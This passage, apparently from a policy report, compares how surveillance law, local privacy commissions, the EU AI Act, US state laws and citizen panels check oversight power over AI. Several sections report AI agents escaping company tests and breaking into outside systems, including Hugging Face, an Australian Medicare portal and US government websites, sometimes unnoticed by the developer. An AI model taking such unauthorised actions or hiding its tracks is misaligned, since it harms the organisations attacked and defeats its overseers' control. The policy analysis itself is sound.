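Expiry dates proved a weaker check than they seem. In April, senators secured a deal on declassifying documents before the House passed a 45-day extension, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). A further extension failed, partly because Democrats objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, and the law lapsed on 12 June. But the court had already approved a year of collection, which could continue until about 17 March 2027.

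Even that date may not be final. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center says that applying for a new approval would extend the old one until the court ruled (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). The intelligence director has told Congress that the lapse hasn't substantially reduced collection. The deadline gave reformers some bargaining power, but it didn't stop the surveillance. An expiry date in an AI law would therefore have to cover permits and court orders as well as agencies and rules.

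In late 2026, supporters of Section 702 hoped to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill. Members of Congress would then have to accept the renewal or reject the whole bill, with no separate vote on requiring a warrant.

### Oakland's privacy commission

Local governments can also supervise surveillance, and local records are easier to inspect. In November 2026, voters in several American cities chose to remove Flock licence-plate cameras or require public approval for them, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Oakland, California, has had a more permanent oversight system for about a decade.

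Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of protests against the Domain Awareness Center, a planned hub for the city's cameras and sensors. The city council set up a temporary committee to write rules for the hub, and the committee's members recommended a permanent body because the technology would keep changing (CityLab, 2019). The commission's duties include advising the council on surveillance equipment and drafting model laws, according to the City of Oakland's *Privacy Advisory Commission* page.

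Since 2018 Oakland's police and other departments have needed the council's approval before they acquire or use surveillance technology, and they must report on each approved technology every year. Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front-End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance* adds that the ordinance protects whistleblowers and bans secrecy agreements with suppliers. Such agreements are a common problem because they prevent police departments from explaining their tools to the public. In 2020 commissioners proposed banning predictive policing and remote biometric surveillance (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2020), and the council later agreed.

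The commission's papers show that the police do submit reports, though often late:

- The chief's 2018 report on work with the FBI's terrorism task force has the date 28 June 2019, although the ordinance set a deadline of 31 January (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2019)).
- A report on the police database CopLink in 2024 was in the papers for November 2025 (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2025)).
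- A report on gunshot detectors in 2024 was in the papers for February 2026, 13 months after the period it covered (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026)).

Commissioners do more than file these reports. A police lieutenant rewrote a report on work with the Secret Service, interviewed the officers involved, and told the commission in 2025 that there were no reported violations (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2025)). In April 2026, police agreed to state in another report, on a tool that tracks whom suspects communicate with, that they had found no violations (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026)).

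In both cases, however, the police were reporting on themselves. Brian Hofer, a member of the commission who had campaigned for its creation, sued the city to get police records he had requested two years earlier. He alleged that officials had broken the ordinance and obstructed the commission, according to The Oaklandside (2021). Oakland's experience is therefore evidence that the police were questioned regularly and partly complied. It doesn't show how often officers break the rules without telling anyone.

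### What carries over to AI

Licensing carries over best to the parts of AI that resemble a power station or a laboratory, such as data centres. A regulator could close an unsafe data centre as quickly as American officials closed Peach Bottom, and the owner could appeal. Nuclear and embryo regulation offer little help with open-weight models, which people can copy over the internet, unlike plutonium or embryos.

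| Feature | Where it has worked | How well it would work for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and inspections | Power stations and fertility clinics | Well for large data centres, badly for copied models |
| A simple legal limit | The 14-day rule | Less well, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling |
| Leaders from outside the profession | The British embryo regulator | Well, if they have independent technical advisers |
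| A free vote on each major new use | Mitochondrial donation | For rare decisions, but too slow for every new model |
| Giving up the riskiest version | Breeder reactors in several countries | Only if the main competitors also give it up or can't catch up |

Speed is the biggest difference. Twelve years passed between the first IVF baby and the British Act. In the meantime, doctors and scientists ran a voluntary licensing scheme, and most had little reason to exceed its limits. AI companies have much stronger commercial reasons to do so, and a legislature that took twelve years would be regulating models that nobody used any more. Parliament's cloning law took three weeks, which suggests that legislators can move faster, but by then they already had a regulator and had agreed on most of the principles.

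Governments also abandoned breeder reactors partly because they didn't need them. Developers and governments expect enormous profits and military advantages from AI, so they would find it harder to abandon. The Flowers commissioners' warning about dependence applies more directly to AI, because hospitals, banks and armies may come to rely on the systems that officials want to monitor.

Official inspections of what people ask AI systems would raise the same problems as Section 702. An inspector who searched stored conversations for weapons designs could also search them for a journalist's name. The software would have to log every search, including any made through a filter, and auditors whom the president couldn't dismiss would have to check the logs. It would also help to apply a ban on secrecy agreements, like Oakland's, to companies that supply the monitoring tools.

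Some secrecy would be necessary, since publishing the details of a test might teach people how to make a pathogen. But in the phone-records programme, the government hid its interpretation of the law as well as operational details, so citizens couldn't object to that interpretation. An AI regulator's reasons for keeping a dangerous test result secret don't extend to its view of whose data the law allows it to inspect.

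## How current AI laws divide and check oversight powers

The European Union and several American states have passed AI laws that anyone can read and courts can interpret. These laws divide oversight among several bodies. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test and breaks into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A legislature or another body must already have set a rule. Someone then has to investigate, judge whether the company broke the rule, impose a penalty and hear any appeal.

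The table compares this decision under the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 (a 2025 law on the most capable models) and the voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The three middle rows apply Bovens's test of accountability.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the rule | European Parliament and member states | State legislature, though each developer writes its own safety plan | The president and the companies |
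| Information | European Commission, which can demand documents and access to models | Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports | Each company's board, which receives an auditor's reports |
| Debate | The company answers the Commission's findings | The company defends itself in court | The board may question managers |
| Consequences | The Commission can fine the company or have a model withdrawn | A court can impose a fine if the attorney general sues | No public authority can impose any |
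| Appeal | Court of Justice of the EU | Higher courts | None |

The European Commission investigates a company, hears its defence and decides the fine. California gives these jobs to different offices, but those offices have much weaker powers than the Commission.

### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has enforced the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

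1. The office can demand documents, such as technical reports and summaries of training data.
2. If the documents aren't enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The company can offer commitments during the process. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and take no further action, much as it does in competition cases.

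The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph estimates that this could exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Inspectors may ask for the same access as the company's employees, including to the model's parameters and the computers that run it. They can also make the company switch off logging so it can't see which tests they run. A company that knew the tests could train its model to pass them.

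The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if a company appears to have broken the law and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. These measures may include keeping a model off the market. This is a strong power for unelected officials, and critics of AI regulation worry about broad terms like "public interest". The paragraph that grants the power sets no expiry date for interim orders, so a company that wanted to end one quickly would have to ask the EU's courts to suspend it.

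### Who checks the Commission

A company facing a fine receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them in writing. It also receives the documents that the findings mention, with other firms' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full versions but may not show them to the company. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission, which is the forum when it questions a company, becomes the actor when it has to defend its decision in court.

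These rules protect companies well, but people who think the Commission is too lenient have fewer ways to challenge it. They can report a suspected breach through a complaint tool, and employees of AI companies can use a confidential whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Neither tool gives the people who use it control over what happens after they file a report.

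The Act also created a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an alert needs the support of a majority of the members, so at least 31 have to agree. Under *Article 90*, the Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to. The advisory forum, which brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, has even less influence, since it mainly gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the member states' representatives.

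Members of the European Parliament can question the commissioners. They can also force the whole Commission to resign by a two-thirds majority vote, but they can't dismiss only the head of the AI Office. The power to remove the Commission is a democratic check, but it is too drastic for a dispute about one model.

Companies have a good deal of influence over the details. They helped write a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act, and Rost reports complaints that the drafting process gave industry better access than civil society. Signing the code is voluntary. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta has refused. Signatories can expect fewer requests for information, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. But companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, so the code doesn't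 give them a veto.

Rost rated the EU AI Act's accountability as "strained", mostly because of how governments have implemented the law. National authorities enforce the rules for many AI systems, but 14 of the 27 member states had designated no authority by the relevant deadline. Christoph describes the Commission unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a report recommending at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. At present the Commission seems more likely to use its powers too little than too much.

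### The first European investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The office found these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

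On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her view that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

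The Commission was planning to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the office wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly.

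The courts may have to decide whether the Act covers AI systems that are not yet on sale. If the companies won, it would cover a chatbot on sale but not an unfinished agent that hacked a stranger during a test. Legislators would then have to close the gap, as the British Parliament did for cloned embryos within three weeks. The EU would probably need much longer, since the European Parliament and the member states would both have to agree.

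### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information. It has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety plan. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

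Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can't fine anyone. Only the attorney general can sue, and a judge can impose up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with yearly sales of $20 billion would be $600 million. Rost notes that SB 53 covers reporting and gives officials no power over whether a company releases a model.

SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A developer whose agents broke into another company's files might therefore not have to report it, unless the agents had deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public learns less than officials do. From 2027, the emergency office will publish a yearly summary without company names.

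New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that they occurred, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A company that reports on itself can leave things out, so several states have considered outside auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits. California's SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and its original version would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

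Auditors who depend on a company's fees have a reason to be lenient. A public register would make it harder for auditors to hide a poor record, but an audit leads to consequences only if the report reaches someone who can punish the company. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes Governor Gavin Newsom's plan for state-licensed auditors to oversee the largest developers continuously. The recommendations in an expert report he commissioned would also let the state order a dangerous model to be shut down.

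### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants a single, light national standard, but by the end of November 2026 none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had become a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

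Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

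These efforts may have influenced states even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over the original. The White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that a bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without opposition but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

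In Congress, the main dispute is whether a federal law should bar states from setting stricter AI rules or set a minimum that states can exceed. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. In November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

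The tech industry prefers one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's group estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but most of this is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use.

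A federal floor would set a common minimum and let states act if the federal regulator became too lenient or came under the president's control, but companies would still face different rules in different states. A federal ceiling would be simpler, but it would remove state regulation as the main alternative if the federal regulator were weak.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would still need Republican votes to do it.

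### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The accord of 29 September 2026 calls for companies to adopt internal controls during training, choose a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, explained that this committee means each company's board of directors. No public authority receives the auditor's reports or can punish a company that ignores them.

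Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the Justice Department and the FBI would deal with any regulatory issues. In October he chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord now has an official overseer, but it remains voluntary, so Clayton can't take a company to court merely for breaking it. He also works for the president and would need the president's support to act.

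In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working alongside a company's engineers could notice a dangerous test before it went wrong, while a yearly auditor would arrive too late. But these pledges are voluntary, so the agreement between the company and the evaluator determines who sees the findings, and the company could end the arrangement if the findings became embarrassing.

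Under Bovens's test, embedded evaluators supply information, and their discussions with managers may provide some debate, but the evaluators can't impose consequences. A legislature could change this by requiring them to send their findings to a regulator. According to Kornbluh, under a bill outlined by three members of Congress, the government would also choose the testers, so companies couldn't choose lenient ones.

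OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning their own standards body, expected to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how companies should report incidents. Görgen objects that companies that were slow to disclose their own incidents would be writing the reporting rules. Their engineers probably know best which details matter, so a public authority could consult them and still make the final decision.

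The government can pressure AI companies even without an AI law, as the Pentagon did when it used its procurement powers against Anthropic, so a voluntary accord may not be the safer choice for people who fear an authoritarian regulator. A law that defined breaches and penalties would at least let a company show that it had complied. Companies can also be sued under a voluntary system. Görgen reports that a legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's anti-hacking law.

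### Is democratic procedure too slow?

Some critics of democratic oversight think AI moves too fast for hearings and court cases. Others worry that public hearings would reveal dangerous information to attackers. Both groups could conclude that a few trusted officials or executives should decide quickly and in private.

A break-in in Australia shows how late disclosure can delay oversight. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, and then did so through a public mailbox. Parliament held a hearing 26 days later, on 6 October.

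OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the break-in and another 10 to 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out. If a 72-hour rule like New York's had applied, the notice would have come 7 to 37 days sooner. California's 15-day limit might have made no difference, because if OpenAI learned of the break-in on 31 August, it would have had until 15 September to report it.

So most of the delay came before any democratic body could act, and letting the company handle the matter privately was slow. The case doesn't prove that parliaments are fast enough, since holding a hearing is easier than deciding on a sanction.

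### Acting first and reviewing later

Legislatures don't have to decide each case as it arises. They can give officials the power to act quickly, then make them justify what they did. For an AI emergency, this could work as follows:

1. The legislature delegates powers in advance. It names an agency and lists the orders it may give, such as cutting an agent off from the internet or delaying a release.
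2. The law defines the triggers. One might be an agent entering an outside system without permission. Another might be a company missing a deadline for reporting an incident.
3. When a trigger occurs, the agency issues a provisional order with written reasons. The order takes effect immediately, but lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it.
4. The judge holds a hearing within those 14 days, behind closed doors if the evidence could help an attacker. The company can challenge the order, and an independent lawyer with a security clearance can question secret evidence that the company isn't allowed to see.
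5. Later, the agency publishes its reasons without the dangerous details. Legislators review how it has used its powers, and a company that suffered from an unjustified order can claim compensation.

Parts of this design already exist. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. The EU's rules delegate powers in advance, allow interim orders, and let a company's outside lawyers read secret documents, but they set no fixed expiry date for interim orders.

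Because of the expiry date, officials have to keep making their case or the company gets its freedom back. A closed hearing is acceptable for a single order about a dangerous test, but judges should publish any ruling on what the law means, because secret interpretations caused much of the trouble with American intelligence courts.

Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, is more worried about regulators who do too little. Her November 2026 proposal would have Congress write clear duties into the law, instead of leaving an agency to interpret vague terms. Companies would have to prove to independent testers that their models meet safety standards, which technical and national security experts would set by a fixed deadline. One senator's plan, which she cites, allows six months. Her proposal doesn't include closed hearings or expiring orders.

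If the agency missed its deadlines, default rules would take effect automatically. Congress used this approach in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by certain dates or a ban on burying that waste would begin. The companies that produced the waste then no longer wanted delay, because the ban was stricter than the standards they might otherwise have resisted.

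Kornbluh would give the agency its own source of funding, so that politicians couldn't easily underfund it. She puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for drug oversight at the Food and Drug Administration. She would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules, as citizens can under environmental laws. These lawsuits matter more now that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies.

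If officials did nothing, her default rules would protect the public from unsafe models, while the expiring orders would lapse and free companies from restrictions that nobody was willing to defend. A single law could use default rules for basic safety standards and expiry dates for emergency orders against particular companies.

### Where this design fails

No trigger works if nobody notices the event. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that OpenAI missed it. Transluce, an independent research group, found the intrusions. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident may even give the company a reason not to look. Legislators could require developers to keep records of what their agents do and let outside researchers examine those records, but agents that hide their tracks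 well might still go undetected.

An order can also come too late. A regulator that acted within a day would be very fast by government standards, but a group of agents could attack many organisations in that time. Kornbluh mentions a bill that would require the biggest AI companies to have a reliable way to shut down their most capable systems. This would help if the developer noticed the attack and could still control the agents. None of the five steps would recall an open-weight model that people had already copied. For these cases the law would have to require tests and safeguards before release, as Kornbluh proposes, and there would be less opportunity to correct mistakes afterwards.

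Officials could get around the expiry date by issuing a new order each time the old one lapsed, much as Orbán's government moved from one emergency to the next. The law could require new evidence for each renewal and limit the total length, after which only the legislature could extend the order. If the danger outlasted that limit, the legislature would have to choose between letting a model that officials considered dangerous be released and extending a restriction that had begun to look permanent.

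Judges may not be a strong check in the first two weeks. They would have little time to understand the evidence and might defer to national security claims, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case. Independent technical advisers would help if neither the agency nor the company chose them. Still, the company's main protection would be the later review and the prospect of compensation.

Default rules can also go wrong. A rule drafted today might block harmless models in three years or miss the most dangerous ones. If Congress made the default very strict, opponents could try to delay the agency so that the default took effect. If the default were lenient, companies would have the same incentive. Lawmakers would need to revise the default regularly, and the slow passage of American AI bills suggests that they might not.

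The public has no part in a closed hearing, although its safety and privacy may depend on the result. An independent lawyer can argue for the public but may not know what most people would accept. The best time to ask people is before an emergency, when the legislature is deciding which dangers should trigger an order and how much freedom to give up for protection. Citizens' panels are one way to ask them.

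## What public participation can decide

Suppose a legislature asks a panel of citizens which AI dangers should allow officials to issue an emergency order. The panel replies that an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers should count, but a chatbot giving bad legal advice should not. If the legislature only consulted the panel, it can disregard the answer. If it asked for a recommendation, it may have promised to explain any disagreement. If it agreed in advance to be bound by the decision, the panel's list becomes the rule.

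Companies and governments describe all three as democratic, so it matters which one they mean.

### Six levels of public power

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, grade such exercises by how much power an authority gives up. The authority can be a company, a regulator or a government, and the scale imitates the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people:

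| Level | What the public's answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because nobody asks | A company writes the persuasion rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority | A panel gives advice, which the company interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Takes effect by default | The panel writes the rules, and the company can veto or amend them only by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Binds the authority | The company has to adopt the rules if they are feasible |
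| L4 | Binds, and the process starts automatically | A new panel meets whenever a set condition occurs, such as the release of a new model |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies that check each other decide when and how to hold panels |

Consultations and ordinary recommendations are both at L1. So is most of the work of the EU AI Act's advisory forum.

The levels measure a process's power, not its quality. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 for individual posts because Meta has to obey its rulings, but it isn't designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI try to be representative but only inform the company. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the scale can be dangerous if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, since the authority would then have to carry out a poor decision.

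"Democratising AI" can also mean something that has nothing to do with voting or panels. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found four meanings in common use:

- use: more people can use AI tools;
- development: more people can help to build AI;
- profits: companies share the money they make from AI more widely;
- governance: more people influence decisions about AI.

The four can conflict. Jeremy Howard's case for open-weight models is mainly about use and development. If voters decided that some models were too dangerous to publish, their decision would make governance more democratic but development less so. Seger and colleagues think governance should take precedence, because wider access is good only if the people it affects want it. Their example is an AI drug-discovery tool that could also design poisons. Relatively few researchers need the tool itself, but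 everyone can benefit from the medicines.

### How Polis finds agreement

Many experiments in AI governance have used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on short statements. It became famous in Taiwan, where it informed the government's rules on ride-hailing services such as Uber. A Polis conversation works as follows:

1. The organiser writes some opening statements. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time, and can add statements of their own.
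2. The software arranges the votes in a matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so it fills each gap with that statement's average.
3. A standard technique called principal component analysis reduces the matrix to a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike are close together.
4. The software divides the people on the map into two to five opinion groups.
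5. For each statement, it estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree, then multiplies these probabilities together to get the statement's score.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the estimate for each group as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2). The added numbers keep a few early votes from producing an extreme estimate, and they give a group that hasn't voted yet a neutral estimate of one half.

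Suppose a conversation has one group of 300 people and another of 100, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Agree in the group of 300 | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 285 | 10 | 74% | 286/302 × 11/102 ≈ 0.10 |
| Statement B | 195 | 65 | 65% | 196/302 × 66/102 ≈ 0.42 |

A majority vote would rank statement A first, but Polis ranks statement B well ahead because both groups mostly support it. Polis's makers designed the score so that one small, united group can keep a statement from ranking highly even when everyone else supports it.

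Multiplying the probabilities can also have odd results. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups, which make up 70% and 30% of the participants, and two statements that each have 60% support overall. The first statement has the support of 60% of each group, so its score is 0.36. The second has the support of everyone in the small group but only 43% of the large group, so its score is 0.43. Polis ranks the second statement higher, even though most of the large group doesn't support it. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its support in the least favourable group, and would rank the first one higher.

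### How much of the result comes from the software

The score also depends on how the software draws the groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and could not reproduce the reported groups from the published votes, because the software starts each calculation from the previous one and doesn't save the steps. When he regrouped the final votes in 112 conversations, he got a different number of groups in 42 of them. He claims only that the same votes can support more than one way of grouping the public, not that his numbers are more correct.

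Polis is also built to report at least two groups, so even a united public would normally appear divided. It can report at most five, which is how many a Taiwanese conversation on AI regulation produced in December 2024, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). Only 104 people had voted, an average of about 21 per group, so an official should be careful about assuming that those groups reflect the divisions in Taiwanese opinion.

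Polis also encourages agreement in less obvious ways. For most of its recent history, the software has shown popular statements more often. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with had 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that everyone disagreed with. Organisers also choose what people can vote on. In the conversations he could classify, they had rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, and participants get no notice when this happens. Some rejected statements were probably duplicates or nonsense, but an organiser could remove awkward ideas in the same way.

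A Polis vote is good at showing which ideas deserve discussion, but it isn't deliberation in the usual sense, so the discussion has to happen somewhere else. Participants can't reply to each other's statements. Half of them spent no more than about four minutes on their first visit, and fewer than one in ten came back.

Fake participants are another danger, because Polis identifies people mainly by a cookie in their browser. Suppose someone added 100 fake accounts to the worked example, all voting against statement B, and the software placed them in the smaller group. Overall support would fall from 65% to 52%, but the score would fall by half, from 0.42 to 0.21. The protection for small groups gives cheats a reason to pose as members of one. For a decision about AI rules worth billions of dollars, organisers would have to check identities and then protect the records of how each person voted.

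### A constitution for a chatbot

The best-documented attempt to use Polis on an AI model took place in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to choose between responses. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to write an alternative. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

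A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. They proposed 1,127 statements, and the organisers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they considered irrelevant. The participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. If all these votes were on the remaining statements, each statement got an average of about 139, and a typical participant never saw most of the final list.

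The organisers then ranked the statements by the Polis score. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so they took the highest-ranking public statements until they also had 95. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. Since the software had found two opinion groups, a statement needed about 85% agreement in each to reach that score. With five groups, the same cut-off would have required about 94% agreement in each, and the public's constitution would have been much shorter.

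About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
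| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group | Slightly higher |

So letting the public write the principles didn't make the model less capable. The model trained on public input declined to answer political questions more often (last row), and Huang and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality. They couldn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

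The sample was less representative than it sounds. The organisers excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed a large part of the population, who will also have to live with AI.

The exercise had a small effect on the products people use. Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at about L1 and say it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had committed beforehand to a procedure for accepting or rejecting the results.

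Anthropic has since written a much longer constitution, which it calls the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. Experts in law, philosophy and psychology helped with it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Anthropic published it partly so that people could give feedback, but the company still decides what goes into it. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that if Anthropic thought the text was inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version people could use.

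### What became of OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI launched a larger programme, offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". Almost 1,000 teams applied. One of the winning teams used Remesh to draft rules on how chatbots should discuss subjects such as vaccines and wars. In January 2024 OpenAI published what the teams had learned, including how hard it was to recruit people with poor internet access. It also said it would set up a team to build public input into its models.

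The clearest result came in August 2025, when OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. OpenAI had asked participants to compare possible answers to sensitive questions, then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and declined others.

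This was better than a grant programme that ended with a few reports, because the company had to show which suggestions it accepted. But OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and made the final decisions, so the exercise was still at L1. It was also about how chatbots should talk, not whether OpenAI should release a dangerous model or how it should contain its agents during tests.

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and three colleagues warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses public involvement to make its product look legitimate. They also point out that people already contribute to AI without any say over it, for example by labelling images or solving the puzzles that websites use to detect bots. Giving these people real influence would require a lasting relationship with them, but most companies ask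 for only an hour of their time.

The two companies' exercises don't prove bad faith, and both companies published more detail than they had to. One useful check is to look for a decision that required the sponsor to give something up. Anthropic gave up very little by adding a line about disability rights. The case for taking such exercises seriously would be much stronger if a panel had told a company to delay a profitable model and the company had obeyed.

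### Taiwan's assembly on online fraud

In Taiwan, public advice preceded a law with real penalties. By early 2024, criminals were filling social media with fake advertisements in which celebrities seemed to recommend investments. The government wanted to act, but heavy-handed rules about online speech would have been unpopular in a country that was under martial law until 1987.

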